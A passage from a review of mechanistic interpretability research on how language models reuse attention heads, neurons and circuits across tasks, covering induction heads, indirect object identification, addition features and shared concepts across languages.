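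Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through training. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction heads had started as function vector heads. This suggests that learning induction might help a head become a function vector head. Alternatively, those heads might do several things at once, with their induction scores falling as their attention became more varied.

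Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether in-context learning requires the sudden formation of induction heads. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of training tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's, and its loss showed no sudden improvement. Yet on 34 tasks that call for generating an answer rather than copying one, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples didn't include the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, which suggests that some of the normal model's few-shot accuracy came from copying answers.

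Function vector heads also formed in the altered model, which counts against the idea that they need a sudden burst of induction heads first. But the altered model still had some induction heads, so the result doesn't rule out that function vector heads need some of them. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition.

### Which heads recur across tasks

A classification prompt presents two problems: which labels are possible and which of them fits the input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that address each. Let $a$ be a head's output, $w_y$ the vector that the model's last matrix uses to score label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the label vectors span. The two scores are

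$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\, a^{\top}(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the right label. A task-recognition head has a large output in the direction of the labels as a group. A task-learning head favors the right label over the others.

In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, because the model usually still gave a label but more often chose the wrong one.

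The task-recognition heads and induction heads, which overlap considerably, were much the same across seven datasets, while the task-learning heads varied widely. This suggests that the reused heads narrow down the possible answers, and that choosing between those answers is more specific to the task. However, all seven datasets involve classifying text, and several are closely related, so the result may not extend to mathematics or code.

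Ablating induction heads also caused large losses in this study, mainly because the model stopped giving valid labels. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, but Yang, Cho and Inoue didn't exclude the heads that belonged to both groups. Copying also helps in classification because the right label usually appears among the examples.

A model can also use the same heads when a task is requested in different ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose outputs, when converted to words, describe the task. For a given task, an average of 73% of these heads were common to prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples. Inserting their activations from either kind of prompt into a prompt that didn't specify the task had similar effects, which is evidence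 of causal reuse across formats. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. One head produced words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital and words for "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Indicating what kind of answer is needed could count as the same job in both tasks, but activations from a related task didn't have the same effect as activations from the right one.

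### Strengthening induction during training

If a shared operation limits performance on many tasks, training a model on it should help with all of them. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing repeated sequences of 20 random tokens into ordinary training text. The chance of inserting one before each piece of text started at 50% and fell to zero by the end of training. Control models trained on ordinary text alone with the same amount of computation.

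In the two smaller sizes, with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the extra practice led to induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them. Few-shot accuracy stayed about the same. At a billion parameters, the control model did clearly better on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list. The researchers then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on those tasks:

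| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads ablated | Ordinary text: random heads ablated | With copying practice: induction heads ablated | With copying practice: random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models with extra practice depended less on their top induction heads, perhaps because they had more redundant ones. The 17% gain from removing random heads suggests that the figures for the smallest model are noisy.

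This is evidence against a simple link between practicing a shared operation and better performance, but the test isn't decisive. At a billion parameters, the control model had higher induction scores in the early layers and more heads with a positive score, so the practice hadn't strengthened induction there. The random sequences also replaced ordinary text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

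Changing how a model acquires its layers had a clearer effect on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a "grown" model, which starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, and a "looped" model, which runs the same eight-layer block twice. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original layers, and ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

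The grown and looped models both gained more from additional context than the ordinary model, and both scored higher on grade-school math problems when the prompt included examples. Their gain from context was larger partly because they predicted early tokens worse. The grown model predicted tokens better than the ordinary one only after about 1,000 tokens, and the looped model never did.

Kapl and colleagues used the same exclusion method as Yin and Steinhardt and found that ablating larger numbers of induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it was built. In all three models, though, ablating function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did.

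## Multi-step circuits used by more than one task

An induction head relies on only one earlier head, but many tasks require a longer series of steps. A model could reuse the whole series in another task, or keep some steps and replace others. The best-known example of such a series is the circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

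### Finding the name that isn't repeated

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. It replaces one head's output with that head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but lets the change directly affect only a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's query. They started from the logits and found the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names.

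The circuit has 26 heads and three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Some induction heads produce the same signal by another route.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Their output changes the queries of the heads in step 3, which then attend less to both mentions of "John".
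3. Mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it, which raises its logit.

The mover heads copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Step 3 is not specific to giving or receiving, so another task could use the same heads if the model had a way to direct their attention.

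The account is incomplete, though, because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

### From names to colors

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's color. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, much as they do with "John", and mover heads copy a color at the end.

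The middle step is different. The repetition marks a word to ignore in the name task, but it marks the object to look up in the color task. The color circuit has what Merullo and colleagues call content-gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. Content-gatherer heads carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt. Blocking their attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colors would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

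The two circuits share 25 heads. Four more are only in the name circuit (three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to), and three are only in the color circuit. The 78% overlap is therefore a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 heads in either circuit. Two random sets of heads of these sizes would overlap by about 4% in a model with 384 heads.

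The repair described earlier forced four heads to attend to the wrong colors, to test whether the missing step would still work in the new task. Redirecting only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, redirecting only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%, and redirecting all four raised it to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes. The mover heads responded as they do in the name task. They attended less to the wrong colors, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colors as well as names. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads lack a useful signal in the color task because the information about which object to look up becomes available only after the layers that contain them.

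The researchers chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the name task's, so most pairs of tasks probably share much less of their circuits. Only 4 of the 18 components in the circuit for completing a range of years also appeared in the color circuit, and 3 appeared in the name circuit. Four of the 16 components in the circuit for naming capital cities appeared in both the color and name circuits, and all four were mover heads.

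The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top heads for the name task also acted as mover heads in the color task, though they weren't among the most important there. A larger model may have more heads that can perform a given operation, so two tasks can use the same operation without relying most on the same heads.

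### Numbers, number words and months

Two tasks may be more likely to share a circuit if one maps directly onto the other, as "January, February, March" maps onto "1, 2, 3". Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* that GPT-2 Small uses several of the same components to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. They embedded the sequences in text such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", so the model also had to pick out the members of each sequence.

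They then removed heads from the circuits one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for the next item over the latest one:

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Detects neighboring items in a sequence | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | Passes sequence information to the end of the prompt | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes its successor | −35% | −28% | −43% |

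The number before the point in a head's name is its layer. Head 4.4 responds to order as well as to the kind of word. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, its attention linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals. The MLP in layer 9, which comes after head 9.1, seems mainly responsible for finding the next item. The right answer usually becomes the model's leading prediction only after this MLP, and removing it lowers performance by more than 90%.

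Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B and also tested them on arithmetic. Ablating the heads from any one of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on 98% to 100% of the two-digit additions it could otherwise do, compared with 33% for random ablations. For subtraction, the figures were 92% to 96% and 20%. The sequence heads matter for arithmetic, though these tests don't rule out that the model needs them for almost any prompt.

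### Combining circuits for string edits

If circuits consist of reusable steps, combining two of them might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a small model with about 58 million parameters, trained on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. They found each circuit by training a mask $m$ that keeps or removes individual activations. The training minimizes

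$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where the first term measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the full model's, and the second penalizes the number of activations kept. Average values replace the removed activations.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped at 0.20 to 0.30. Chance could account for some of this overlap, because the largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would overlap at 0.24. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its first symbol to the end overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they were worse than several others at doing each other's tasks.

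Reuse often worked in only one direction. The circuit for "repeat", which outputs a string twice, was 90% accurate at copying a string once, but the copy circuit could not repeat a string. Most of the copy circuit lies inside the larger circuits, so Mondorf and colleagues suggest that those circuits may include copying as a step. An average score can also hide a circuit's failure. When they tested the copy circuit on the swap task, it matched the full model's predictions with a score of 0.64 out of 1 over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

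The most striking result came from "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol again. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do this, but keeping every activation that belonged to either gave 78% accuracy. The combined circuit copied strings with 80% accuracy, which was lower than the repeat circuit alone. Combining the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shifting but lowered accuracy on reversing from 96% to 45%. The full model can already do all of these tasks, so a combined circuit may gain an ability partly because it leaves more of the model running. Such gains don't show that one circuit's output feeds into the other.

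Simple unions also failed in a speech model. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extracted 39 circuits, each for recognizing a single vowel or consonant. When they merged two vowel circuits by keeping every weight in either, the denser circuit dominated, and some weights that one circuit needed harmed the other. They got better results by rescaling the circuits and merging them one weight matrix at a time, rejecting any merge that noticeably hurt recognition. The merged system transcribed 64.8% of two-sound syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for the separate circuits. Many circuits can therefore be made to share weights with little loss, but the researchers created much of that sharing themselves, and they used a separate circuit and a fixed template to put the sounds in order.

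### Counting down to a goal length

These comparisons all began with tasks the researchers had chosen in advance, which makes it hard to tell how widely a circuit applies. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) instead studies one task in detail and then searches ordinary text for other uses of the same mechanism. The task was for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to follow requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always gets the length right when asked for up to ten words.

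To find where the model stores the goal length, the researchers patched activations between requests that differed only in the length they asked for. Suppose one request asks for six words and the other for ten, and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. The researchers would stop the ten-word sentence after the fifth word and replace the activations at one token of its request with those from the six-word request. If the model then favors "telescope" as the next word, the activations at that token contain the goal length and later computation uses it.

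Patching the token "-word", which follows the number, began to have this effect around layer 4. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18, so later positions must get the goal length from that token by then. Three attention heads in layer 18 write noticeably more information from "-word" into the sentence than the others. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grows steadily and peaks just before the goal, whatever the goal length.

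The heads can compare the current position with the goal through ordinary attention, because the query reflects the position and the key reflects the goal length. Two of the heads attend more strongly as the text approaches its goal, because their queries and keys are most similar when the position is close to the goal length. For the third head, which is active early, the query and key are most similar before the text reaches the goal. All three heads use the same keys, so their different timing must come from their queries.

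The model can also infer a goal length that the prompt doesn't state. If a prompt contains two random strings of the same length, the model predicts that a third will be that long too. Dunefsky and colleagues suspected that it stores the length at the mark that closes each string. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The keys for these inferred lengths also resemble the keys for lengths stated in words. When the researchers matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length with the most similar key in another, the relationship was nearly linear, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope works like a conversion rate between units such as words and characters.

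The keys and queries both lie along curves, which line up where position equals goal length. Gurnee et al. had earlier found this geometry in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a circuit that decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In both models, the similarity between query and key falls with distance from the matching point, then rises slightly. Gurnee et al. attributed this ripple in Haiku to fitting a curve into fewer dimensions. The two models have separate weights, so they can't share a component, but both seem to have learned the same way of comparing a position with a goal.

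### Searching for the countdown in ordinary text

To look for other uses of the countdown, the researchers built a probe, a direction that they could compare with the model's activations on any text. For a distance of $d$ words from the end of a planned sentence, the probe was

$$v_d = \bar a_d - \bar a_{\text{other}}$$

where $\bar a_d$ is the average output of layer 18's attention at that distance and $\bar a_{\text{other}}$ is the average at all other positions. They ran such probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. They kept the passages with a high reading, had a language model label them and picked out the interesting ones by hand.

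The probes responded near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, where the model has to infer that it is reading a tweet and roughly how long a tweet can be. They also responded near the end of cryptographic hashes, DNA sequences, rounded numbers, lists of coin tosses and cells in text tables. In a haiku, their response was highest at the line break before the final line.

This method is "unsupervised" in that researchers didn't specify which tasks the probe should look for, and it found uses that a researcher would be unlikely to guess. It also led, through the DNA example, to the experiments on repeated strings. Those strings are the best-supported second use of the countdown, because patching confirmed that the stored length affects the prediction, and the three heads' queries and keys matched as expected.

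For tweets, tables and haiku, the evidence supports overlap more than causal reuse. A high reading means the layer's output resembles its output near the end of a planned sentence, but other heads in the layer could contribute to that resemblance. A more direct test would be to ablate the three heads and check whether tweets and table cells then end in the wrong place.

### When a shared head isn't enough

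Even a head that works across several tasks may not determine the model's answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why seven models with up to 7 billion parameters make mistakes with closing parentheses. A line of code such as `print(str(str(456` needs three, and each model has a single token for each count from one to four. Every model handled one and two perfectly, but most did poorly on three and four.

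The researchers converted each head's output into scores for the four tokens and checked whether the correct token scored highest. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for one number of parentheses, six for two numbers and one for all four. Many of the 27 may not track parentheses, since a head that always favors the same token would be perfectly accurate whenever that token is correct. The head that handled all four numbers attends mainly to the first function name with an unclosed parenthesis. It was almost 100% accurate, compared with 96% for the full model.

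MLP neurons were more limited, and none was accurate for more than two numbers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a positive or negative amount. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b raises the logit for a single parenthesis when that amount is negative and for four when it is positive. But the same vector also raises the logit for three, so the neuron promotes a wrong answer along with the right one. Rai and colleagues found this kind of imprecision in heads too. Because the logits depend on the sum of these contributions, many unreliable components can outweigh a few reliable ones.

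In GPT-2 XL, multiplying the outputs of ten of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The model already had heads that could solve the task, but their contribution was too small. Two tasks could therefore share a working head and still have very different scores, depending on what the rest of the model adds.

Strengthening heads from earlier steps of a circuit can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten reliable heads gave nearly perfect accuracy on four parentheses, but boosting five more heads that act earlier in the prompt reduced it to 4%. Rai and colleagues also boosted the 20 best parentheses heads while the larger models wrote whole programs. On a standard coding test, Llama-2-7B improved from 11.6% to 17.1%, while CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9B changed by less than a percentage point, despite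 nearly perfect parentheses on the synthetic prompts.

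## Arithmetic features used across formats and contexts

The parentheses task only requires counting to four. Addition has far more possible inputs, and the same sum can appear as an equation, a line of code, a story or an unstated pattern in a table. Addition is therefore a good test of whether a model uses the same units for the same computation when the format changes.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. To find what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

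The model doesn't add the digits from right to left and carry the 1, as children learn to do. It works along two paths in parallel:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Some features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

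Both paths influence the logits of the possible answers. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5, but only 95 is close to 92. In principle, the last digit will still pick out the right answer if the rough estimate is off by as much as four, so the model doesn't need an explicit carry.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had reported a similar division in 2024, with MLP layers mainly approximating the size of the answer and attention layers mainly computing properties such as whether it was even or odd.

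When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore not reliable evidence about its circuits.

### The same lookup without a plus sign

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute a measurement ends. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts minute 45.

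Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year the model has to predict. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of causal reuse, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, so the last digit changed as it should if the feature does the same job in citations as in sums. But the researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often the model uses the feature this way.

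The model can also use the result of an addition in different ways. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9. When other features indicate that the expression continues, the features for 4 + 5 also supply the 9 that the model multiplies by 3.

The Anthropic researchers couldn't explain how the model recognizes that a text calls for addition or how it determines which numbers to add. Their method doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do, which may be an important part of the answer.

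### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described addition in terms of geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that all three represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, and the number returns to the same position every $T$ steps. The circle with period 10 therefore encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. The first entry, $a$ itself, stretches the circles into a helix.

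To add two numbers, you add their angles, much as you would move the hand of a clock:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The other circles are useful alongside the one with period 100 because neighboring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighboring numbers are easier to tell apart on the circle with period 2, where they are on opposite sides.

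To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer for the new number. They compared the helix with the full activation for that number and with its projection onto the nine directions in which activations vary most:

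| Task | Full activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The helix accounts for most of the effect in addition and subtraction. It accounts for less of the effect in multiplication and division, which probably also use other information about the number.

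In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the rotation itself. The network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so to add angles it would need something like

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

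which involves multiplying information about one number by information about the other. They also acknowledged that rotation might be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, where the representation of the sum had less causal effect.

### A collection of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had argued that models add with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. They examined individual MLP neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found that many respond to simple patterns. One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a certain number leaves a particular remainder. Each neuron makes the right answer only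 slightly more likely, but their combined effect makes it the most likely output.

The model could still do most of its arithmetic when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the other neurons in the middle and later layers with averages. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less.

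Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model gets some problems wrong. They found that on these problems, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A shortage of relevant neurons was not the cause, because the problems it got wrong matched more rules, on average, than the ones it got right.

### Whether the two descriptions conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic explanations, but the two overlap more than these labels suggest. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also marks one position on the circle with period 10. The rough path in Claude resembles the rules about ranges, and its last-digit path resembles the rules about remainders.

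The main disagreement is about how the neurons work together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) gives the best evidence on this. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that write the result of an addition to the residual stream. Zeroing these neurons lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%.

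The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' output vectors add up to a vector that points to the right position on that group's circle. The neurons can also multiply two inputs, as the formula above requires. When the model adds hours to a time, for example, one neuron combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. This rule is narrow, but together with the other period-5 neurons, the neuron helps calculate the sum's remainder when divided by 5.

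For addition, the two descriptions are largely compatible, because individual neurons follow narrow rules while groups of neurons do something close to rotation. But the heuristics account explains more. A neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180 doesn't fit a repeating pattern with a period of 100 or less, and the helix doesn't fully describe multiplication and division. Mistakes aren't evidence for one account over the other, because imperfect rules and noise in a rotation would both cause them.

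### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six places around that circle instead.

The researchers showed this by locating the part of the residual stream that holds the result and swapping only that between prompts. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting the result of the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of swaps from month questions into sums gave the predicted number, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and none gave a month. The model also kept 3 and 15 distinct at this stage, although both correspond to March.

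The model uses many of the same neurons in every version of the task. Of the 28 neurons for ordinary addition, 16 met the researchers' threshold for months and 15 met it for weekdays. The 28 also included 25 of the 26 neurons for hours.

Despite this sharing, accuracy was 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. In some of the month errors, the model added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. When the researchers transferred its internal result from these wrong answers to an ordinary sum, it gave the correct total in 63% of cases. The model also couldn't do explicit modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder of a sum after division by 12, even though the question about months requires essentially the same calculation.

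*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the shared circuit gives reason to expect Llama-3.1-8B to handle unseen additions in various forms, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. These results qualify that claim. The condition is demanding, since a correct sum doesn't help if the model can't convert it to the form the question needs. Feucht and colleagues also studied only one model and only questions that count forward.

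### Equations, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the neurons in the heuristics account stay the same when the format changes. They gave three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as equations, Python code and short word problems. For each format and operation, they used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ranked them by exact patching. They looked only at the later layers and the last token of the prompt.

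They measured overlap with a three-way Jaccard index:

$$J_3 = \frac{|E \cap C \cap W|}{|E \cup C \cup W|}$$

where $E$, $C$ and $W$ are the top neurons for equations, code and word problems. If each set were a random fraction $p$ of the neurons, the index would be about $p^2/3$, or roughly 0.00002 for 100 neurons per layer in the largest model. It would also keep rising as the sets grew.

For all four operations, the overlap between formats peaked at about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a small core of neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. Noise could also explain some of the decline, because small effects are harder to rank consistently.

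They then tested the shared neurons causally by replacing the activations of all other neurons in the later layers with averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer nearly restored full performance on addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. The shared neurons are sufficient only in a limited sense, since the attention heads and earlier layers remained intact. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while ablating equally many random neurons had little effect.

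The most informative test used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. Using about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when they came from code. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none of the wrong answers.

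Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because that format uses a different circuit. This is convincing for the last stage of the calculation, because later layers can use activations copied from another format. But those activations come from a correct solution to the same problem, so they may already contain the answer. The original mistake could have occurred much earlier, when the model was reading the problem or selecting the numbers.

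The models' accuracy on multiplication shows how much these other steps could matter:

| Model | Equations | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The neurons also seem to have similar, though not always identical, roles in each format. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% with shuffled labels. For the other operations, the figure was 20% to 25%, still well above chance.

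### Widely used but narrow

A unit can be useful in many contexts and still compute very little. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 contributes to equations, astronomical tables and journal citations, but supplies only a last digit in each. Two of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B compute even less, tracking only whether a sum is odd or even. Removing both makes the model more likely to choose a month next to the right one.

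Changing the operation may affect which neurons a model uses more than changing the format does. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation, so even addition and subtraction rely on partly different neurons. The comparison between operations and formats is only suggestive, because the studies of each measured overlap differently.

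Better addition neurons wouldn't help a model recognize that a citation requires addition, or convert a sum of 14 into February. Overlap with a numeric circuit could therefore predict accuracy on some tasks but not on others that use the same neurons.

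## Shared concepts across languages

The prompt "The opposite of small is" shares almost no tokens with its Chinese translation, so a unit that plays the same role in both can't simply be responding to particular words. Researchers can also test transfer fairly directly by controlling whether a fact appears in a model's training data in one language, then asking the model about it in that language.

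### Three stages

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) summarize an account proposed in much recent research, in which early layers convert the input into a space of concepts common to many languages, middle layers work on those concepts, and late layers convert the result into words of the output language.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a paragraph and its translation with overlapping features, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers ran the model on English paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations, then calculated the Jaccard index between the features active in two versions of the same paragraph, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features at the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. Haiku's features overlapped more than a smaller model's did,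 especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This overlap is consistent with shared circuits, but it doesn't show that the shared features cause the model's output in each language.

### The opposite of "small"

The same researchers traced the causal steps by which Haiku answers "large", "grand" and "大" when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features at the word "small" represent its meaning, and features at the end of the prompt represent the request for an antonym. Together, they activate features that promote the concept of largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt, partly from its opening quotation mark, and help select the word for "large" in that language.

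If these parts are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. The researchers tried this with each part:

| Part | Features removed | Features inserted | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
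| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | An antonym of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are good evidence of causal reuse, because features from an English prompt had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations. The researchers used six times the normal level, although about four times was enough to change the answer in all three languages.

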